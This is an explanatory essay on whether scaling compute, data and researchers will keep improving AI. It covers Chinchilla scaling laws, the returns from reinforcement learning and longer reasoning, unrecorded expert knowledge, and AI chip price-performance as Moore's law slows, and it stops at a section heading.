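# Whether scaling compute, data and researchers will keep improving AI, and the problem of unrecorded expert knowledge

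## What does it mean for scaling alone to drive AI progress?

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means improving models by using more computing power, more training data and more people working on the methods. Developers have relied on it for over a decade. Since 2010 the compute, or amount of calculation, used to train the largest models has grown by a factor of four to five each year, according to *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI. This growth may not continue, because computer chips no longer improve at the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Even if it does continue, it may not be enough, because some of what skilled people know may never have reached the written or digital records from which models learn.

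### How developers train a model, and what they put into it

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the error at that point is −log p. A probability of 1/2 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar, chemistry and the habits of good programmers without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the text, but it can learn them only to the extent that the text contains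 evidence of them.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text but is not yet good at doing a job. Developers usually train it next on worked examples, and then use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. This happens in RL environments, which are practice settings such as a code repository with automatic tests. RL is the technique behind "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Because the model produces the attempts itself, RL needs tasks and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, rather than the existing writing and recordings that pretraining needs.

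Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that training datasets for general-purpose models have recently grown by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Researchers, the third input, find methods that reach the same result with less compute or data. They increasingly work through AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

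These inputs are hard to separate. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and larger models need more data. Gains from better data can also be mistaken for gains from better methods. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, suggests it is quite plausible that improved data accounts for a large part of the measured gains in training efficiency.

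### The argument for continued gains, and the argument against

The optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Chips improve more slowly than they did in the heyday of Moore's law.
2. Spending on chips is rising fast enough to outweigh the slowdown, so total compute keeps growing.
3. Developers can still turn extra compute into better models, given enough data and suitable methods.
4. Better models earn more money, which pays for the next increase in compute.
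5. Therefore capability will keep growing.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the compute spending of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The claim that extra compute still improves models rests on a long run of benchmark gains and on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute.

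Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* comes close to stating the whole argument. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of writing. It treats data as the less scarce input because public text and other media would together last at least a few more years, and because models can use compute to generate data for their own reasoning training. But Epoch AI limits extrapolation to tasks on which models already show some progress. It gives no date for the rest, which included proving a substantive new theorem unaided. That example was soon outdated, as by August 2026, according to Epoch AI, 6% of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. A forecast from scaling can therefore miss breakthroughs as well as obstacles.

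The counterargument starts from the tasks on which extrapolation has least to go on.

1. A model acquires a skill from evidence of that skill, either examples in its training data or graded attempts.
2. Much of what experts know is in no record.
3. More compute, and more data of the kinds already collected, add no evidence of this knowledge.
4. Therefore more of the same inputs will miss it.

When an engineer designs a bracket, the drawing records the chosen shape but leaves out the rejected ones and the engineer's hunch that one of them would crack at the weld. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit. This argument does not depend on Moore's law and would hold even if compute were free and unlimited.

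The argument's weakest step is the move from "no record" to "no way to learn". A model that has processed thousands of finished drawings might work out some of the reasons behind them, as a good student does. How often that happens depends on how well it generalises, or transfers what it has learned to new cases. Forethought distinguishes trained networks, which generalise badly, from learning algorithms, which generalise well. A network that has learned chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, used one algorithm to master both games. On this view, an algorithm that learned from as few examples as a person needs could pick up a trade from a few months of messy experience. The reply has force, but it depends on an algorithm that developers do not yet have, so it no longer defends the claim that scaling alone is enough.

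Both conclusions could be true, because capability could keep rising by most measures while AI lags well behind at some kinds of expert work. The two sides would then disagree about how much valuable work depends on unrecorded knowledge and how long the lag would last.

### Three kinds of data shortage

People who warn that AI is "running out of data" may mean a shortage of quantity, quality or coverage, a distinction Forethought credits to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley. Suppose a developer wants a model to build financial forecasts in spreadsheets. With a shortage of quantity, the developer has some good spreadsheets but needs more. With a shortage of quality, the developer has plenty of spreadsheets, but novices made most of them and the formulas are clumsy. With a shortage of coverage, the developer has plenty of excellent finished spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst built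 one, such as where the analyst started, which assumptions looked suspicious and what the analyst threw away.

Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage have different remedies. Methods that extract more from each example help with quantity. Filtering out bad examples and paying experts for good ones both raise quality. Forethought expects raising quality to get harder once models surpass the best people, because developers will no longer have better existing work to draw on. RL offers a way past that level because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. More or cleaner data of the same kind, such as spreadsheets, would not fill a gap in coverage. The argument from unrecorded expertise is about coverage, so evidence that the supply of text will last into the 2030s does not rebut it.

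Training data can also fail to cover a skill because the skill is new. Models understand the Transformer, the network design behind most of them, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and codebases, and hardly at all from the paper that introduced it. If AI systems invent its successor, no such material will exist. Forethought calls this problem a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress but not stop it, since AI systems could use some compute to write the missing material themselves.

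### How far capability has come

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress because models soon reach the top score. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them, and a model gets a higher index value by doing better on harder benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

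Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark, which converts a model's index value into an expected score. In its simplest form, the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's index value, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a sets how steeply scores rise. If a were 0.2, a model 7 points below the benchmark's difficulty would score about 20%, and a model 7 points above it would score about 80%.

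Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the index scores of models that set a record on release. It found that scores had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier models without reasoning. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The trend line for that week was at 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the model was about five months ahead of trend and just inside the interval. Some of that lead may be an artefact, because scores change slightly as Epoch updates the index. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a score of 161 in the data behind the trend line and 162 in a separate breakdown of scores by subject.

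Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists results from testing such a model before release. The model produced complete designs for three electronic devices, all of which worked, and settled two open questions about black holes. It also put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours.

So the premise that developers can still improve their models looks sound as of late 2026. The index is much less informative about the counterargument, because benchmarks need written tasks and gradable answers, which tends to leave out skills that nobody has recorded. Progress is also uneven within the index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the OpenAI model scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *How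 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. That result fits the counterargument, though models can fall short at office work for reasons unrelated to missing records.

### Three readings of "alone"

Whether scaling alone can drive progress depends on what "alone" excludes. On the strictest reading, it excludes new ideas, so developers only scale up today's methods. Recent history does not fit this reading well, because the index began rising more than twice as fast when a new way of training arrived. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that ideas and scale work together. RL for reasoning worked only once models were large enough, and more RL compute then brought further gains. This is a good case that scale was necessary, but it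 does not show whether scale would have been enough without the new idea.

A looser reading allows new methods but no new kinds of data, so researchers can train only on the sort of material they already have, such as web text and public code. The counterargument is strongest against this reading. AI companies, however, already go beyond this restriction by paying professionals to demonstrate their work step by step. Much of the disagreement over whether scaling "works" is about whether buying these demonstrations counts as scaling up the data or proves that the old data were not enough.

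"Alone" can also mean without contact with the world beyond the data centre. Models may then practise, write their own training data and even carry out AI research, but they have no contact with factories, clinics or customers. Part of Forethought's forecast relies on this kind of isolation. In its first phase, scaling continues until AI matches people at AI research. Next comes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software inside a data centre. In the last phase, AI systems are deployed broadly and learn thousands of occupations from data specific to each. So even this bullish forecast requires data from outside the data centre for models to learn most jobs. It differs from the sceptics' view mainly in estimating that developers could gather that data in months, which again assumes the better learning algorithm.

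### What researchers expect

Few people who have studied the question accept either argument without qualification. Epoch AI expects compute, investment and data to keep growing to 2030, but says nobody knows how much more scaling is needed to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. Forethought thinks data shortages will not stop an intelligence explosion once it begins, but finds it plausible that they will delay the step before that, automating AI research. Data on coding is abundant, but there is much less data showing good judgement about which experiments to run, and what models learn through reinforcement learning has so far transferred only narrowly.

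Among researchers more widely, doubt was common in early 2025. A survey accompanied AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. According to van der Weij's summary, 76% of the 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI. About two thirds were academics and 19% worked in companies, so staff of the laboratories that do most of the scaling can have made up only a small part of the sample. The survey also predates any model scoring above about 145 on Epoch's index, as the report came out in March 2025.

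The survey question was only whether scaling would reach general intelligence, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect many more years of useful gains. The technology news site TechSpot interpreted the result more broadly, as a sign of growing scepticism about the industry's spending on computing power.

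## Does more compute still make models better?

A developer may commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run before knowing how good the model will be. The bet is reasonable because a language model's error falls along a fairly regular curve as compute increases, and researchers can measure that curve on small models and extend it to larger ones. But the curve describes only errors in predicting text. Since 2024, developers have put much of their extra compute into reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer, and the evidence on those uses is newer and more limited.

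### How error falls with compute

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error per token after pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from the limited number of training tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Their sum is the reducible error, L − E. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

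For each training token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes total compute C of about 6ND operations. If compute is fixed, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The best split between model size and tokens can be derived in three steps.

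1. Replace D with C/(6N), so that for a given budget the error depends only on N: L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.
2. Set the derivative with respect to N to zero, which finds the model size with the lowest error. The result is αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so at the best split the two reducible terms stay in a fixed proportion.
3. Solve for N and D. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). With these substituted, both terms shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

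When size and data are in balance, the reducible error is proportional to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β). The published exponents give γ = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30%, since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70. Halving the error takes about 90 times the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the law by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an older model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter, and it did better on nearly every test. An earlier law, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had led developers to use most of their extra compute for larger models.

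The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents made the errors worse. With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the gain from ten times the compute rises to about 34%. The new fit also implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implied about 70. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the best ratio barely changes with scale because the two exponents are nearly equal.

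The corrected formula gives the following values for Chinchilla and for larger models with the same balance of size and data. The last column converts the average error into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives to the actual next token.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible error | Total error | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.97 | 13.9% |
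| 10 | 0.104 | 1.92 | 14.6% |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.89 | 15.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| No limit | 0 | 1.82 | 16.2% |

The lower rows are extrapolations, and the formula is better at dividing a compute budget than at predicting error far beyond the models it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse as the models being predicted used increasingly more compute than the fitted ones. Developers also depart from the best split to get models that are cheaper to run. They train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter and accept a higher error than the same training budget could achieve. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off as deliberate overtraining.

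### Why error and skill can diverge

In the table, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the average probability by less than two percentage points. This average can understate how much more useful a model becomes, because it covers every token, and most tokens in a document have little to do with expertise. In a medical report of several hundred words, the diagnosis may take up three. A model that learned to get those three words right would be far more useful, but its average error would hardly change.

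Long tasks can also turn a small improvement into a large one. If a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. A large drop in error can also make little difference to a job, when the drop comes from text unrelated to that job.

Chinchilla's results were uneven in this way. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The two models produced toxic text at about the same rate, although Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of a standard collection.

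E is the term in the formula that matters for the argument about unrecorded expertise. It is the error of a perfect predictor of text like the training text, so a model that reached it would have learned everything that helps to predict such text. A smooth curve is therefore good evidence that compute will keep improving what models learn from records, but it is not evidence about skills that leave no trace in those records.

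### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the largest training runs

For several years, OpenAI increased training compute by roughly 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT model. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, a large pretrained model that many people found disappointing. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI said OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first new GPT model to use less than the one before.

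The press had already declared scaling over in late 2024, and GPT-5 seemed to confirm it. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that the growth of pretraining compute had "stalled out".

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI's choice to use compute where it would bring the largest gains. Before reasoning models, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Applying the new methods to a model as large as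 GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

Chips were also scarce. Continuing the old trend would have meant a run of about 10^27 FLOP. That would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips used to train models, by You's estimate, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work, including serving customers. Although GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are counted.

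Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Epoch estimates that the model used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest estimate in its database, as Our World in Data reported in December. That is roughly 1,600 times Chinchilla's compute and nearly twice the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

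The true record may be higher, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and includes Anthropic's Mythos 5 among them as a guess.

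GPT-6 Astra shows that the pause in scaling was temporary. It is weaker evidence about pretraining alone, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pretraining and RL without separating their effects.

### How well reinforcement learning scales

Models get much less information from each unit of compute in RL than in pretraining. In pretraining, a model's prediction of each token is checked against the actual text, whereas in RL on a mathematics problem, the model may write 12,000 tokens and learn only whether its answer was right. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP.

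RL also needs the model to succeed occasionally. In a common form of RL, the training program compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same problem and adjusts the model towards the attempts that beat it. If all the attempts fail, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it one time in 10,000 has a 0.16% chance.

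Better pretraining can therefore make later RL more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) proposes using chess to study how to divide compute between pretraining and RL. Its models first learn from human play, then improve through RL, where a program can check every move exactly.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord used charts published by OpenAI to estimate how much models improve with more compute. Two charts show how its first reasoning model, o1, performed on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. With 100 times as much compute for thinking at the time of use, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much RL training, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each increase in RL training added about half as many points as the same increase in thinking, so going from 20% to 80% through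 RL would take about 10,000 times the compute (100 × 100). A chart for the next model, o3, roughly agrees, showing a rise from 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in RL training.

Ord then estimated how much more compute it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which had needed about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggested that matching it through thinking would take about 1,000 times as much thinking compute. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, so matching it through RL would take about a million times as much RL compute.

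The early gains from scaling RL were cheap because RL started with very little compute. If pretraining costs 1 unit and RL uses 1% as much compute, multiplying RL compute by ten raises the total training bill from 1.01 units to 1.1, or about 9%. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase raises the bill from 2 units to 11. Ord expected "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ran out.

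These figures rest on a few points read off one company's charts, mostly for one contest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this objection and adds that better methods can steepen the slope. Because the scale is logarithmic, a new method that doubled Ord's slope for RL would shrink the 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold.

A controlled study by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, gives some idea of how much methods matter. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular intervals, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share it got right:

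R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

Here R₀ is the starting score, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets the steepness of the curve. If s is 1, a model has made 9% of the gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore raise the score a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much compute the developer already uses relative to C_mid.

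Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. Different recipes had different ceilings. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many popular tricks, such as changing the order of the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones.

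Epoch points out that ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, a widely used earlier method, though at far less compute than o1 or o3 used. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include ScaleRL, reports that a larger starting model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute.

The curve applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and extra compute in this study meant going over the same problems again. So we can't infer much from its ceiling about what a developer could gain by adding new problems or new kinds of work.

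*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) found that an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the observed results about equally well. The S-curve's flat top usually appears only with more compute than most researchers have. Both curves' forecasts for runs with twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. ScaleRL's main test was also a doubling, which is far smaller than the factors of 10,000 and a million in Ord's argument. Researchers can now forecast the next step of an RL run fairly well, at least in mathematics, but published work hasn't established the returns from much larger increases in compute.

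### Thinking for longer

A model can also use more compute after training by writing out more reasoning before it answers. Benchmark scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time the length of the reasoning is multiplied by the same factor. Ord finds that 100 times as much reasoning often raises a model's score from about 20% to 80%, though some models level off earlier on some tests.

RL helps models make good use of longer reasoning. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built from it. When both reasoned at equal length, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. Ord considers this bad news for costs, because a developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model.

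Epoch accepts much of this. It agrees that more thinking is often a cheaper way to improve on a task the model can already do, and that much of RL's value comes from helping models work productively for longer. But RL also makes it possible to do tasks that an older model could not do with any amount of thinking, and the price of a given result falls quickly.

On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At the top of that range, a task that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch warns that the trend may make smaller models look better than they are,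 because they can do better on benchmarks than in varied work.

The high price of long thinking mostly affects the newest models. Supply is also growing. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity itself grew 2.6-fold.

### The argument from diminishing returns

Critics of scaling often point out, correctly, that each improvement costs more than the last, as the scaling laws have always implied. In the table above, the first tenfold increase in compute reduces error by 0.053. The next reduces it by 0.035 but costs ten times as much. Progress can stay steady only if compute keeps multiplying. Whether more compute remains worth buying depends on how much the extra skill earns, which the formula doesn't include.

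AI progress has not slowed, as it should have by now if the returns to compute were collapsing. The best scores on Epoch's index rose by about 20 points in the 14 months before GPT-5 and by 24 in the 15 months after it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The model also helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, and OpenAI says it can lay out a printed circuit board in standard design software.

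It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from larger training runs. According to Epoch, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but did not always produce the best models. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not rate it clearly above smaller rivals.

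The known record has grown slowly since then, less than doubling in the 14 months from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra. Either some developers made much larger runs that Epoch has no figures for, or much of the recent progress came from better methods, more RL and longer thinking. Those also take compute, both for experiments and for use. Compute would therefore still matter under the second explanation, but the size of the final training run would have become a poor measure of how much is used.

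Ord's forecast has not failed either, since it allowed for a jump or two beyond GPT-5. It will face a harder test once RL makes up most of the training costs at every leading company, because each further tenfold increase in RL will then raise the total cost of training nearly tenfold.

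## Can compute keep growing as Moore's law slows?

Steady progress needs compute to keep multiplying. Developers can get more compute by spending more on chips or by buying chips that do more calculation per dollar. Chips no longer improve almost automatically, as they did under Moore's law, but AI chips have kept improving for other reasons, and spending has grown even faster than the chips have improved.

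### Density, cost and price-performance

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip, the one with the lowest cost per component, was doubling every year. Adding components to a chip spreads the fixed costs over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip, so at any given time there is a number of components that minimizes the cost of each one. In 1975 Moore slowed his forecast to the now familiar doubling every two years.

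People now use "Moore's law" for at least three different measures:

- **Transistor density** is the number of transistors on each square millimetre of chip.
- **Cost per transistor** is the cost of a square millimetre of working chip divided by the density.
- **Price-performance** is how much calculation per second a dollar of hardware buys. It equals transistors per dollar multiplied by calculations per second per transistor.

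For decades these improved together, but density gains have since shrunk. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, says its 3-nanometre process fitted about 1.6 times as many logic transistors into a given area as its 5-nanometre process. Memory cells, which take up much of a modern chip, hardly shrank. The 2-nanometre process, which entered mass production in late 2025, raised density by only about 15% for a chip with a typical mix of circuits. Moore's law would have implied a 100% gain over the roughly two years that took.

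Small density gains make it hard to lower the cost per transistor. If a new process fits 15% more transistors on a wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, but the wafer costs over 15% more, then each transistor costs more. Milind Shah of Google told chip engineers in 2023 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation, from the early 2010s. Intel, however, had argued in 2017 that its own cost per transistor was still falling because its density gains outweighed the higher cost of its wafers.

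Price-performance has held up much better. Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of 24 kinds of AI chip sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid. After inflation, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), so performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years.

Most of that improvement came after mid-2024. Price-performance had risen by only 6% a year until then, but roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend that depends so much on one switch is an unreliable guide to the next five years, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar, or an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

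### Where the improvement came from

The same two chips show roughly how much of the improvement came from cheaper transistors. Nvidia lists 15.3 billion transistors for the P100 and 208 billion for the GB300, about 14 times as many. Since the price rose 5.5-fold, transistors per dollar rose only about 2.5-fold, or 11% a year. The rest of the improvement, a factor of about 15, came from getting more calculation out of each transistor. The selling prices used here include Nvidia's profit and the chip's memory, so manufacturing costs may have changed by a different amount.

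**Specialised circuits** account for much of that factor. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers. A general-purpose chip uses much of its area and energy to fetch and decode instructions, whereas a matrix unit does a whole block of multiplications on a single instruction. Nvidia added matrix units in the generation after the P100. Designers can still refine these units, but they can't repeat the large gain from introducing them.

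**Lower precision** means storing each number in fewer bits. The P100 is fastest with 16-bit numbers and the GB300 with 4-bit ones. Shorter numbers take less memory and need smaller circuits, and neural networks work well despite a surprising amount of rounding. Epoch's measure leaves out most of this benefit because it multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits therefore shows no gain. The GB300 is about 800 times as fast as the P100 in operations per second without that adjustment.

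The measure still includes some of the benefit of using shorter numbers. The circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks roughly with the square of their length, so halving the length can make room for more than twice as many multipliers. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor, the GB200, but is no faster at 8 bits. A developer whose training run needs 8-bit numbers would not get the improvement the measure shows. Gains from shortening numbers are also close to their limit, since halving 4 bits twice would leave a single bit.

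**Packaging** joins several pieces of silicon so closely that they work as one chip. The machines that print chips can only print pieces up to a certain size, so Blackwell connects two very large ones. Packaging makes each chip more powerful and reduces the time spent sending data between chips. But two pieces of silicon cost about twice as much as one, so packaging improves price-performance less than it improves the speed of each chip.

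**Memory** has to deliver numbers fast enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, so AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory placed right beside the processor. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, this memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Even if every other component became free, component costs would fall by only 37%. Epoch also found that memory and packaging, not the supply of processor silicon, were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

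Buyers can also save money by changing supplier. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit, because Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what Nvidia charges its customers. Avoiding Nvidia's margin can lower the price of compute considerably, but a buyer can do it only once. Large buyers are already moving toward TPUs. Broadcom, which makes them with Google, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, by Epoch's estimate.

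Price-performance has kept improving despite the end of cheap transistors, and nothing suggests it will stop abruptly. But the gains from specialised circuits, lower precision and cheaper suppliers all have limits, so assuming 49% annual improvement in the 2030s looks optimistic.

### Splitting the growth between chips and money

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, it grew about sixfold. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

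Growth in capacity is growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance. Capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, so spending on AI chips has risen by about 68% a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68). On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally, higher spending accounts for about 56% of the growth in compute and better price-performance for about 44%.

If spending stopped growing, improving price-performance would still raise the capacity sold each year by 49%. It would then double every 21 months (log 2 / log 1.49 = 1.74 years) instead of every nine.

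The split is approximate, because the two growth rates cover slightly different years and the estimate of price-performance is uncertain. At the ends of the confidence interval for price-performance, spending growth would be 84% or 51% a year. If price-performance had improved by only 11% a year, as transistors per dollar did between the P100 and the GB300, spending would have had to rise by about 125% a year. The central figure for spending growth fits well with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts growth in the large cloud companies' capital spending at about 70% a year.

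The leading AI developers are growing faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic's spending on compute rises fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch. At the end of 2025, the two companies together used only about 15–20% of the AI compute in operation. The rest served other developers, cloud customers and older uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people.

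### What the cloud companies are spending

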